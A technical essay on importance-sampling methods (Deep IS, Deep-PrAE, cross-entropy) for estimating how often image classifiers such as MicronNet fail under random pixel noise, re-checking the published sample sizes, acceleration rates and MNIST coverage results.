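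The surrogate's output depends only on 32 weighted sums of the pixels. Any part of the noise that doesn't affect these sums makes x longer without changing g, so the nearest failure has none of it. The same is true in every later round, so all the dominating points lie in a 32-dimensional slice of the 1,024-dimensional space. The solver could therefore work with 32 coordinates instead of 1,024 pixels, but it would still have the 72 yes/no variables.

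### Why the list becomes so long

The number of flat-sided pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat surface, so 32 neurons give 32 surfaces. In two dimensions these surfaces are lines, which cut the plane into at most 529 parts. In five dimensions the maximum is about 243,000. In 32 or more dimensions every on/off combination is possible, which gives 4.3 billion parts before the later layers divide them further. Many parts contain no failures, but each one that does may need a dominating point.

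Each half-space also covers a smaller share of directions as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the distance from the photograph to the nearest failure varies by direction between r and 1.11r. A dominating point is at least r away, so its half-space can contain a failure at 1.11r only if the failure's direction is within about 26° of the point's. Covering failures in every direction takes at least 7 points in two dimensions, 20 in three and about two trillion in 32. Real failures lie in only some directions, but even a small share of two trillion points is more than a solver can find.

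Arief and colleagues report that their search took 72 hours to find 100 points, or about 43 minutes per point. They then stopped searching and built the proposal from those 100, although they describe the total number of points as extremely large and much greater than 100. They don't say whether the 100 points belong to one photograph or are spread across all 43, which would average about two per photograph.

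If the solver completed every round, these are the most significant points on the list, and every learned failure outside their half-spaces is at least as far from the photograph as the hundredth point. This doesn't give a useful bound on the missing probability, because almost all the noise is also farther away than that point.

However, the estimate does not need the complete list. The search has to cover every learned failure, including those so close to the photograph that real noise, which has a length of about 32, almost never produces them. Some of the missing points may therefore be needed for the search but not for the estimate.

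### How a missed point inflates the variance

The traditional theory requires the complete list of dominating points. A proposal is *asymptotically efficient* if its relative variance grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/μ as the failure probability μ shrinks. Naive Monte Carlo fails this test because its relative variance grows like 1/μ. A mixture over all the dominating points passes if there are finitely many.

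Bai and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example what happens if a point is missing. The noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and failure means x ≤ −2 or x ≥ 1. The dominating points are −2 and 1, but the proposal is centred only on 1. As σ shrinks, the formulas give:

| σ | μ | Share of μ at or below −2 | Chance that a draw lands there | E[weight²] / μ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
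| 1/3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 1/4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

This proposal has a far higher variance than naive Monte Carlo, for which the last column would be 1/μ. At σ = 1/4, a draw at −2 has a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁷. Such draws almost never happen, but the variance depends on the squares of their weights, which grow faster than the probability of a draw shrinks farther into the proposal's tail.

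A missed region doesn't always have this effect. For a proposal centred on a, the average squared weight from any region is exp(|a|²) times the probability of that region under a normal distribution centred on −a, the mirror image of a. The variance stays under control if every failure is at least 2|a| from this mirror image. In the example, the mirror image is −1 and the missed region begins only one unit away. If the region began at −3 or below, the proposal centred on 1 would be asymptotically efficient on its own, as Bai and colleagues also found.

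### Probabilistic efficiency

The table also shows that enormous variance can be harmless, contrary to the traditional theory. At σ = 1/4, the missed region holds only two parts in 100 billion of μ, so leaving it out barely affects the estimate, as in the earlier example with a missed region at −5.

Bai and colleagues propose *probabilistic efficiency* as an alternative to the variance criterion. It requires the estimate to be close to μ with high probability for a moderate sample, one whose size grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. The strong version requires the relative error to shrink to zero as failures become rarer, while the weak version only requires it to stay below 100%, so that the estimate has roughly the right magnitude.

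To prove that a proposal meets the strong standard, they split the failure set into a main part and a neglected part and require three things:

- The main part's share of μ approaches 1.
- The proposal is asymptotically efficient for the main part.
- The chance that any of the n draws lands in the neglected part approaches zero.

With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error is then at most

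√( V / (n(ε − nh)) ) + μ₂/μ,

where V is the relative variance for the main part alone, h is the chance that one draw lands in the neglected part, and μ₂ is the neglected part's probability. For σ = 1/4, V is 4.51. With 10,000 draws and ε = 5%, the formula gives 9.5%. The traditional criterion would demand about 3 × 10¹³ draws for a relative error of 10%.

For normal noise, a proposal centred on only the nearest dominating point meets the strong standard if the full list of dominating points is finite. If several points tie for nearest, the proposal has to include all of them. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-step random walk that fails if it strays too far up or too far down, with both directions equally likely. At σ = 0.2, the estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ using only the upward point and 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ using the mixture over all the points. The one-sided estimate had a narrow confidence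 interval even though it missed about half the failure probability.

The guarantee holds only if the sample is not too large. A large enough sample would eventually include a draw from the neglected part, and that draw's huge weight could ruin the estimate. A tester who doubts the estimate therefore can't rely on drawing more samples, as they normally could.

Bai and colleagues also warn that the theory may not apply at a given noise level, and that the estimate may then be too low. In their example, failure means x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1.01, with σ = 1/4. The second region is only 1% farther away and accounts for 46% of μ, but a draw from the proposal centred on 1 lands there less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. An estimate from 1,000 draws will therefore miss that region and be 46% too low. They consider this error arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude, but they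 call for methods to detect it.

The theorem applies to this example in the limit, but the second region's share of μ falls below a tenth only when μ is around 10⁻⁴⁹, far below any failure rate that a tester of image classifiers would care about. The theorem also assumes that the number of dominating points stays fixed as failures become rarer. At a real noise level, many slightly farther regions can together outweigh the nearest one, as in the earlier example with a thousand regions. The list for the traffic signs is extremely long, so the theorem alone can't justify stopping at 100.

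### The MNIST experiment

Bai and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. They trained a small network with two ReLU layers of 20 neurons each, which classified about 95% of the test images correctly. They then chose one correctly classified image and added independent normal noise to each of its 784 pixels, with a standard deviation σ between 0.1 and 0.2.

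They ran the search on this network itself. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, or about 100 minutes per point. That is more than twice as long per point as for the traffic signs, although this network has 40 hidden neurons and the surrogate has 72. This may be because the hardware was different, or because a digit can be mistaken for any of nine others while the surrogate has a single output.

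They built proposals from between 1 and 41 of the points and drew 100,000 weighted samples from each. The estimates hardly changed with the number of points, but the confidence intervals tended to widen as points were added. One would expect this if the first point covers most of μ, because an equal mixture sends most of the draws away from it. The estimates also agreed with those from 10 million naive Monte Carlo samples at the noise levels where naive sampling produced enough failures. This check was fairly coarse, since there were about 117 failures at σ = 0.2, which gives a relative error of 9%.

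A second check was much stricter. They ran naive Monte Carlo ten billion times at each of four noise levels to get accurate reference values. They then repeated the weighted estimate many times, with 10,000 draws each, and counted how often its 95% confidence interval contained the reference value:

| σ | Reference value of μ | Share of μ in the first point's half-space | Intervals that contain μ, 1 point | Intervals that contain μ, 100 points |
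|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| 0.19 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.18 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 87.4% | 93.3% |

At σ = 0.17 the intervals from one point did better, containing the reference value 94.9% of the time. Using a single point therefore gave good estimates but somewhat understated their uncertainty. Bai and colleagues also tried intervals about 50% wider, which contained the reference value at least 97.7% of the time.

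Using one point worked well, even though about a fifth of μ lies outside its half-space, because the proposal still sampled the failures there. At σ = 0.2, about 0.9% of its draws were failures outside the half-space, or about 900 in a sample of 100,000. On average, these had about 14 times the weight of the failures inside, which probably explains why the intervals were too narrow.

This doesn't match the theorem, which assumes that the sample contains no draws from the neglected part. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and resolve it by redefining the neglected part as only the failures too close to the mirror image of the first point, where none of their draws landed. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can leave out points whose failures the proposal reaches anyway. It doesn't test the effect of missing an isolated region, because the reference values rule out a large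 one around this image.

The geometry was also simple. A single flat boundary at a distance of 0.855 from the clean image, measured in the same units as σ, would reproduce the probability in the first half-space to within 5% at all four noise levels. The first layer has only 20 neurons, so the network's output depends on 20 weighted sums of the 784 pixels. MicronNet's failures may depend on many more such sums.

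Finally, the MNIST search ran on the tested network, so the first point was that network's nearest failure. Deep IS searches the surrogate instead, and the surrogate's nearest failure may not be MicronNet's. The MNIST results therefore support shortening an accurate list of points, but they don't show what happens when the surrogate's errors make the list inaccurate.

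## The traffic-sign experiment and its numbers

Arief and colleagues published their traffic-sign results in 2022. The conference paper covers two noise levels, σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, and the longer version adds Iterative Robust Deep IS, the variant of Deep-PrAE that collects its training samples in batches. The table combines results from both papers. "Draws" means the reported sample size for 10% relative error. The acceleration rate is the naive Monte Carlo sample size divided by the method's sample size, and the degree of conservativeness is the method's estimate divided by the naive reference value.

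| σ | Method | Estimate of μ | Draws | Acceleration rate | Degree of conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Naive Monte Carlo | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 90,239 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Deep IS | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ * | 44,204 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Deep-PrAE | 8.62 × 10⁻³ | 21,203 | 4.3 | 10.02 |
| 0.2 | Naive Monte Carlo | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18,181,798 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Deep IS | 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 418,983 | 43.4 | 1.02 |
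| 0.2 | Deep-PrAE | 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ | 118,370 | 153.6 | 14.26 |
| 0.2 | Iterative Robust Deep IS | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ * | 199,372 | 91.2 | 9.54 |

\* Calculated from the published degree of conservativeness.

At face value, Deep IS came within 9% of the reference at the higher noise level and within 2% at the lower one, where it used 43 times fewer draws than counting. The Deep-PrAE estimates were 10 times too high at the higher noise level and 14 times too high at the lower one. The extra batches reduced the estimate at the lower level by a third but took 1.7 times as many draws. Both upper-bound methods gave estimates above the reference, although nothing guarantees this for pixel noise, which is unlikely to be monotone.

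No replication of the experiment appears to have been published since. Arief's slides for a 2025 talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, report a newer Deep IS result, but it concerns simulated driving scenarios, where the method needed 4.1 times fewer samples. The journal version of the Deep-PrAE paper by Arief and colleagues comes with code and data, but its abstract mentions driving algorithms, not traffic signs. Neither traffic-sign paper points to any code. For now, the best way to check the results is to see whether the published numbers agree with each other.

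### The naive sample size at σ = 0.2

The acceleration rates follow correctly from the sample sizes, but the naive sample size at σ = 0.2 is too small. Counting needs about 100/μ draws for a 10% relative error, which is 50 million at μ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. A run of 18,181,798 draws would produce about 36 failures, with a relative error of about 17%. *HOLMES* (2026), a paper on estimating how often electronic circuits fail, uses the same rule of 100/μ. It describes the result as 90% accuracy with 90% confidence, which is somewhat generous, since reaching that level would take about 270/μ draws under a normal approximation.

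The figure for σ = 0.3 is also low, at 90,239 draws compared with about 116,000 from the formula, but this could be chance. If the tester stops as soon as the relative error computed from the sample reaches 10%, the run ends at about the hundredth failure. With μ = 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, about one run in a hundred reaches that failure within 90,239 draws. At σ = 0.2, a run would need 100 failures where 36 are expected, which essentially never happens.

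The number 18,181,798 probably came from a formula. It equals 20(1 − μ)/μ for μ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, correct to the last digit. The sample-size inequality in both papers is

n ≥ (1 − μ) / (μδε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable relative deviation from μ and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The factor of 20 results from δ = 5% and ε = 100%. With ε = 10%, the factor would be 2,000.

In the conference paper, Arief and colleagues say they used more than 18 million naive draws to compute the reference value. They may have planned the run using this formula and an early guess at μ, and then carried it out. In that case, 18,181,798 is the planned number of draws, not the number at which the relative error reached 10%. But in the longer version, they describe the whole naive sample as 100,000 draws with a single failure.

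The reference value does not quite fit a run of that length either. With 18,181,798 draws, 36 failures would give an estimate of 1.98 × 10⁻⁶, and 37 would give 2.035 × 10⁻⁶. Neither estimate reproduces the published degrees of conservativeness, 1.02 and 14.26, even allowing for rounding. The reference value must therefore come from a different number of draws, or from an average that weights the photographs unequally.

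### What happens to the 43-fold acceleration

If Deep IS really reaches a 10% relative error with 418,983 draws, correcting the naive sample size makes the method look better. The second-last column below uses 100(1 − μ)/μ for the naive sample size:

| σ | Method | Published acceleration | With the corrected naive size | Compared with counting the method's own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Deep IS | 2.0 | 2.6 | about 3 |
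| 0.3 | Deep-PrAE | 4.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Deep IS | 43 | 119 | 117 |
| 0.2 | Deep-PrAE | 154 | 422 | 29 |
| 0.2 | Iterative Robust Deep IS | 91 | 251 | 26 |

However, Arief and colleagues may have applied the same looser standard to Deep IS. If its 418,983 draws also gave a relative error of 17%, it would need about 1.15 million draws to reach 10%, and the acceleration would still be 43.

The last column matters for the two upper-bound methods because they estimate a larger probability than μ, and larger probabilities are easier to estimate. At σ = 0.2, Deep-PrAE's target is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Counting an event with that probability takes about 3.5 million draws, so the method is 29 times faster than counting, not 154 times. At σ = 0.3, its target is 8.6 × 10⁻³, and counting would need about 11,500 draws, roughly half as many as Deep-PrAE.

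Arief and colleagues attribute the larger relative error of Deep IS mainly to its smaller estimate, and their numbers support this. At σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of a single weighted draw works out to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for Deep IS and 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ for Deep-PrAE, so Deep IS is more precise in absolute terms.

The draws also differ in cost, because Deep-PrAE's final draws don't run MicronNet at all.

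### How much the agreement with the reference proves

A reference value based on 36 failures has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Deep IS has its own error of about 10%, so the ratio of the two estimates has an uncertainty of about 19%. Their agreement within 2% is partly luck, because even if both methods worked perfectly, they would agree that closely only about once in 12 attempts.

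The data are compatible with Deep IS runs that typically give estimates between about 0.7 and 1.5 times μ. The proposal could therefore miss a failure region holding a quarter of μ without this comparison revealing it, but the result rules out a gross underestimate, such as the factor of 44 in the earlier one-dimensional example. The two estimates at σ = 0.3 also agree, since their 9% difference is well within their errors. Together, the two comparisons are reasonable evidence that the surrogate led the search to most of the failures that matter at these two noise levels.

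### Why Deep IS needed so many draws

If the failure boundary were flat and the proposal were centred on the nearest failure, about 520 draws would be enough at σ = 0.2. Deep IS needed 800 times as many. At σ = 0.3, about 350 draws would be enough, and Deep IS needed 125 times as many. The table shows how much various causes could contribute to the excess at σ = 0.2, still assuming flat boundaries.

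| Cause | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| None (ideal proposal) | 520 |
| 43 equally vulnerable photographs, each with an ideal proposal | 520 in total |
| All failures belong to one photograph, but the draws are split equally among 43 | 18,000 |
| Only one of 100 centres is useful | up to 62,000 |
| The centre is 26° off | 41,000 |
| The centre is 33° off | 420,000 |
| All failures belong to one photograph, and only one of its 100 centres is useful | up to 2.2 million |

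An error of 33° in the direction matches the reported figure at σ = 0.2, but it can't be the whole explanation. The directions of the dominating points don't depend on σ, so the same error should appear at σ = 0.3, where it would raise the requirement to only about 9,400 draws, far fewer than the 44,204 that Arief and colleagues report. Useless centres could explain the number of draws at σ = 0.3 almost exactly, since their limit there is about 45,000, but they could explain only a seventh of the draws at σ = 0.2. A combination of causes seems more likely.

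Centres that contribute little or nothing to μ are probably part of the explanation. In the MNIST experiment by Bai and colleagues, the first dominating point accounted for 78% of μ at σ = 0.2, the second added only 11%, and the seventh, ninth and tenth added nothing measurable. An equal mixture over 100 such points would take about 98% of its draws around centres that together account for little of μ.

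The theorem that Bai and colleagues use for complete lists of dominating points allows any fixed positive shares, so a tester could give the nearest centres more draws. If distance is a good guide to importance, this would remove much of the waste without another search.

Missing points are harder to assess. With so many draws, the proposal might occasionally reach a missing region, but the number of draws gives no information about regions it never reaches.

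The 43 photographs complicate all of this. Both papers define the proposal for a normal distribution p with a single mean, which fits one photograph. With 43 photographs there are at least three ways to proceed:

- The tester searches for 100 points per photograph. If each search takes 72 hours, they take 129 days in total when run one after another.
- The tester finds 100 points in total. The proposal for each photograph is then very incomplete.
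- The tester finds 100 noise patterns for one photograph and adds the same patterns to all the others. Most of the directions would then probably be wrong.

Arief and colleagues don't say which option they chose. The published time of 72 hours makes the first unlikely, unless they ran the searches in parallel.

### The 659-fold acceleration at σ = 0.125

In the longer version, Arief and colleagues also compare Deep IS with naive Monte Carlo at σ = 1.0 and σ = 0.125. At σ = 0.125, they report an acceleration rate of 659, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that efficiency improves by over 600 times. They say they approximated the naive sample size using the inequality above, because counting had come to require too much computation. The sample sizes behind the ratio appear only in a chart, and neither the text nor the table gives an estimate of μ for this noise level.

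The inequality requires a value of μ, which naive Monte Carlo couldn't supply, so the value presumably came from Deep IS. If so, an underestimate of μ would make naive Monte Carlo appear to need more samples and make the acceleration look larger.

The choice of δ and ε matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that Deep IS took one million draws, so the naive sample size was 659 million:

| Factor 1/(δε²) | Implied μ | Acceleration at 10% relative error |
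|---|---|---|
| 20, as in the figure for σ = 0.2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 |
| 100, which corresponds to 10% relative error | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 659 |
| 2,000, for δ = 5% and ε = 10% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 |

The last column doesn't depend on the assumed million draws, so the true acceleration could be anywhere from 33 to 3,300. The last row is unlikely if Deep IS took about a million draws, because μ would then be higher than at σ = 0.2 even though the noise is weaker.

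All three implied values of μ are far above what a flat boundary predicts. Reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.125 increases the distance to the boundary from 4.61 to 7.38 standard deviations, which for a flat boundary lowers μ to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Counting would then need about 10¹⁵ draws, and an acceleration rate of 659 would mean that Deep IS took between 4 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹³ draws, depending on the factor. Even the lowest number would take more than a year at 10,000 images per second.

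An average over 43 photographs can fall more slowly than this. In the most favourable case for flat boundaries, all the failures at σ = 0.2 come from one photograph, and the average at σ = 0.125 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Even in that case, Deep IS would have needed at least 1.4 billion draws.

The flat-boundary model does fairly well across the two noise levels that have naive reference values. Fitted to σ = 0.2, it predicts μ = 1.06 × 10⁻³ at σ = 0.3, where the reported value is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. It could still fail at σ = 0.125 if some photographs have small failure regions very close to them, because those regions would contribute little at higher noise levels and dominate at lower ones. Without the estimate of μ and the number of draws, we can't tell whether this happened or the calculation went wrong, so the 659-fold figure shouldn't count as a measured result.

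The speedup would be disappointing if μ really were 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. An ideal proposal would need only about 900 draws, making it more than a trillion times faster than counting. Even with every centre 33° off, Deep IS would be about 86,000 times faster.

### Total cost

The acceleration rate compares only the final draws. Deep IS also needs 40,000 labelled training examples, time to train the surrogate, and 72 hours to find the dominating points. Labelling the examples adds less than a tenth to the 418,983 classifier runs. Arief and colleagues give no training time, but such a small network should train quickly. The search for dominating points adds by far the most time.

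Whether importance sampling is worthwhile depends on how fast the classifier runs. Wong and colleagues report that MicronNet takes 32.19 milliseconds per image on a Cortex-A53, a low-power processor for embedded devices, and that each image requires about 10 million multiply-accumulate operations. The other speeds in the table are assumptions. At 10,000 images per second, the network performs about 10¹¹ such operations per second, a small fraction of what a modern graphics card can do.

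| Images per second | Time for 50 million draws | Smallest μ that 72 hours of counting can estimate within 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (Cortex-A53) | 18.6 days | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 83 minutes | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 | 8 minutes | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

On the embedded processor, Deep IS would take a little over three days including the search, about a sixth of the time for counting. But a tester doesn't need to use that processor unless its arithmetic differs from the test machine's in ways that affect the results. At 10,000 images per second, counting finishes in under an hour and a half, while Deep IS takes three days. For the main result at σ = 0.2, Deep IS probably took longer than counting would have.

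A naive run of this size is realistic. Running MicronNet fifty million times takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Bai and colleagues' reference runs on MNIST took about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ in total, at about 16,000 multiplications per image.

A three-day search could be worthwhile for larger systems, because their simulations can run much longer than that. Arief says in his slides that he ran simulations for about a month to compare computer-vision models with 99.99% accuracy, though he doesn't give the number of simulations or the time each took.

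For MicronNet at 10,000 images per second, Deep IS becomes faster than counting when μ falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Under the flat-boundary model, μ reaches this threshold at around σ = 0.17, slightly below the lower of the two main noise levels. If each photograph needed its own 72-hour search, the threshold would drop to about 10⁻⁹. The advantage grows very quickly as μ falls further. At μ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, counting at 10,000 images per second would take about 4,000 years.

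A tester can use one search for every noise level, since the dominating points stay the same. But a retrained classifier has a different failure set, so the tester has to collect new labels, train a new surrogate and search again. This makes Deep IS less useful for ranking alternative designs during development, which is one of its intended uses.

### Checks that would settle the open questions

Arief and colleagues could resolve much of the uncertainty without new experiments by publishing the number of draws, failures and dominating points for each photograph, the rule for averaging the 43 results, and the estimate and sample sizes at σ = 0.125. They could also state whether the relative errors come from one run or from many.

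The most useful new experiment is a longer naive run. A billion draws at σ = 0.2 would produce about 2,000 failures and reduce the reference's relative error to 2.2%. At 10,000 images per second, this would take 28 hours, less than half the time of the original search. A second run at σ = 0.18 would test Deep IS on rarer failures. The flat-boundary model predicts μ of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ at that σ, so reaching a 10% relative error would take about 660 million draws, or 18 hours.

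The failures from a naive run can also reveal gaps in the Deep IS proposal. Dividing a failure's weight under that proposal by μ gives roughly the number of Deep IS draws needed before failures of that kind appear in the estimate. If this number is far above 418,983, the published run probably missed them. The share of naive failures with such values estimates the share of μ that is missing. This check takes no further runs of the classifier. If none of the original 36 failures had a value above 418,983, the missing share would be below about 8% with 95% confidence.

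Finally, a tester could repeat the estimate with 10, 30 and 100 dominating points, as Bai and colleagues did on MNIST, and then with a newly trained surrogate. If the estimate rises as points are added, the list of points is still too short. If the two surrogates give estimates that differ by more than their errors, at least one has missed a region. Agreement would be weaker evidence that neither has, because both could miss the same region if they learned from the same 40,000 examples.

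## Other ways to build a proposal in many dimensions

Deep IS uses pass-or-fail labels to learn where failures lie, then needs a 72-hour search to find the centres of its proposal. Other methods avoid that search by moving the samples towards failure in stages or by following the classifier's gradient. Most of them need more information from the classifier than a label.

### A score in place of a label

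A classifier computes a number for every class and answers with the class that has the highest one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, turn these numbers into a margin score for each input:

s(x) = (highest number of any wrong class) − (number of the true class).

The classifier fails when s(x) ≥ 0. Suppose it gives one noisy stop sign 6.1 for "stop" and 4.0 for the strongest rival, "no entry", and gives another 6.1 and 5.8. Then s(x) is −2.1 for the first image and −0.3 for the second. Deep IS records both as "correct", although the second is much closer to failure.

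Such scores can show the direction u of the nearest failure even if no image in the sample fails. A simple estimate of u is the sum of the noise patterns, each weighted by its score minus the average score. If the boundary is flat and the score rises linearly along u, 40,000 ordinary noisy images give an estimate about 9° from u.

The score should use the network's raw outputs (logits), not the softmax probabilities computed from them. If the true class's logit is 20 higher than its rival's, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1. A score based on that probability would then be the same for many different images.

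A tester with access to the network's internals can also compute the gradient, which gives the effect of every pixel on the score. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) counts one gradient as two runs of the classifier, however many pixels there are.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method fits a normal proposal to the worst inputs found so far, and repeats this until failures are common. Beh, Simatos and Morio (2025), in *Some contributions on the adaptive importance sampling scheme ‘cross-entropy’ in high dimension*, describe these steps:

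1. Draw n inputs from the current proposal, which at the start is p.
2. Rank them by score and keep the worst fraction ρ, typically 5% to 10%. The mildest score among them is the threshold.
3. Give each kept input its weight p(x)/q(x), and compute the weighted mean and covariance.
4. Use the normal distribution with this mean and covariance as the next proposal. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure boundary.
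5. Draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute the usual weighted estimate of μ.

The weights in step 3 ensure that each refit describes how p behaves beyond the threshold. For the flat boundary at 4.61, with ρ = 10% and an unlimited sample, the proposal along u develops like this:

| Round | Threshold | Mean after refit | Variance after refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.17 |
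| 2 | 2.28 | 2.62 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 3.31 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 4.41 | 0.04 |

In the sixth round about 16% of the draws fail, so the refitting stops. By then the proposal's variance is far below one half, and the weights in the final estimate have infinite variance. The narrowing also slows the method down, since a tester who refits only the mean and leaves the proposal's variance at 1 needs three refits instead of five.

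### Why the covariance fails first

With 1,024 pixels, the mean has 1,024 entries and a full covariance matrix has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 distinct entries. For a flat boundary, estimating either from k equally weighted kept draws multiplies the average squared weight by roughly exp(number of entries / k). For the covariance, this approximation holds as long as k is much larger than 1,024.

| Refitted quantity | Entries | Kept draws for a 2.7-fold penalty | Draws per round at ρ = 10% |
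|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,024 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Full covariance | 524,800 | about 525,000 | about 5.2 million |

Five refits of the full covariance would take about 26 million runs, more than half the number that counting would take at this failure rate. With only 10,000 draws per round, the method fails because the 1,000 kept inputs span at most 999 directions around their mean, which leaves at least 25 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The proposal is then confined to a slice with no volume, so its weights are undefined.

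The number of entries can't be the whole explanation, however. In their slides, Beh and colleagues show that the method already performs poorly with ten inputs when the failure probability is around 10⁻⁷, although a 10 × 10 covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries.

A single draw with a large weight can also distort the covariance estimate. In *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2025), the estimate becomes accurate only when n/d grows faster than the largest weight in the sample, with weights scaled to average 1. For example, with 1,024 inputs, a typical draw lies about 32 units from the centre, so it adds its weight times 1,024/n to the estimated variance in its own direction. If n is 10,000, one draw with a weight of 10 adds a false variance of about 1 in a random direction.

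Narrow proposals produce large weights. If λ is the smallest variance of the current proposal in any direction, and failure doesn't depend on the narrow directions, the transition from inaccurate to accurate estimates occurs at a sample size of about d^(1/λ):

| Smallest variance λ | 100 inputs | 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.17 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

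These growth rates omit constants, so they indicate orders of magnitude at best. Beh, Morio and Simatos also prove that samples much smaller than d^(1/λ) can fail when the narrow direction is exactly the one that matters, as with a flat boundary. For other failure sets, the transition can occur at smaller sample sizes.

The last row uses the variance after the first refit in the worked example. The cross-entropy method is meant to move towards the ideal covariance, which is very narrow along u, so each successful step makes the next estimate harder.

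### Polynomial sample sizes

Beh, Shadmi and Simatos prove that, contrary to a common belief, importance sampling doesn't have to use a sample that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. If each refit of the cross-entropy method uses a sample much larger than d^κ, for some fixed exponent κ, the final estimate converges to μ however slowly the final sample grows. A polynomial sample size is therefore enough, and the tester needs it only for learning the proposal.

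The paper proves that κ exists but doesn't give a way to compute it after the first refit, and its reasoning suggests a value of at least 8. For a 1,024-pixel image, κ = 8 would require a sample of about 1,024⁸, or 10²⁴, which is out of reach. The condition is only sufficient, so a smaller sample may still work.

The theorem also assumes that μ stays above some positive number as inputs are added. A fixed μ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ formally satisfies this assumption, but the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed at that value. The later phase-transition theorem makes the same assumption, and its constants depend on 1/μ. According to Beh, Morio and Simatos, almost nothing is known about the case where failures become rarer as the dimension grows.

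### Adapting only a few directions

The tester can avoid most of the covariance problem by keeping the proposal's variance at 1 in all but r chosen directions. The tester estimates the covariance as before but keeps only the variance along each chosen direction. With r = 1, the proposal consists of a mean with 1,024 entries, one direction and one variance.

If failures drawn from the ideal density were available, Beh, Shadmi and Simatos show that the learning sample would only have to grow like r × d. Getting such failures is the original problem, of course, but the result explains why these proposals are promising. The choice of direction then decides how well they work. Three candidates are:

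- the direction of the estimated mean, which needs only scores;
- the direction in which the estimated variance is smallest, which also needs only scores;
- a *failure-informed subspace*, which needs gradients. The tester smooths the boundary between failure and success, computes the gradient of the logarithm of this smooth function at many failures, and takes the directions in which these gradients are largest on average.

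Beh, Morio and Simatos compared the first two with the full covariance on three test functions. They repeated every estimate 200 times, with 2,000 draws in the final step.

| Test function | Inputs | μ | Draws per refit | Full covariance | Smallest-variance direction | Mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | very poor | very poor | satisfactory |
| Quadratic | 334 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 | did not converge | very poor | better, still difficult |
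| Large loan losses | 334 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 | did not converge | very poor | satisfactory |

"Very poor" means the runs either didn't converge or gave errors near 100%. The loan example has the strongest check, because its reference value comes from 50 billion naive samples, which should put it within about 0.3% of the truth.

The direction with the smallest estimated variance is a bad choice because, with too few draws, some estimated variances are small by chance. The projection keeps this error, so the next proposal is too narrow and the next covariance estimate is worse. In these runs, the smallest estimated variance shrank towards zero while the largest grew. Runs that used the mean direction instead usually had a larger minimum variance and did better.

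An improved cross-entropy method replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth function of the score, so draws just short of the threshold still get a little weight. This method also performed badly with the full covariance. On the linear function, projecting onto the mean direction and projecting onto the smallest-variance direction gave similar median errors, though the smallest-variance direction was slightly more consistent. The mean direction was clearly better on the other two functions.

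On the quadratic function with 334 inputs, the failure-informed subspace and the mean direction gave similar errors, even though the subspace's smallest variances were tiny. Beh and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the directions, and say in their slides that the smallest variance is "not the entire story". The mean direction can also be used on the loan example, where the gradient method can't be applied directly because the score counts defaults, so it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

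All three functions are easier than you would expect from their number of inputs, because the linear one depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the quadratic one on two, and the loan losses approximately on two. Nobody knows how many such sums determine MicronNet's failures.

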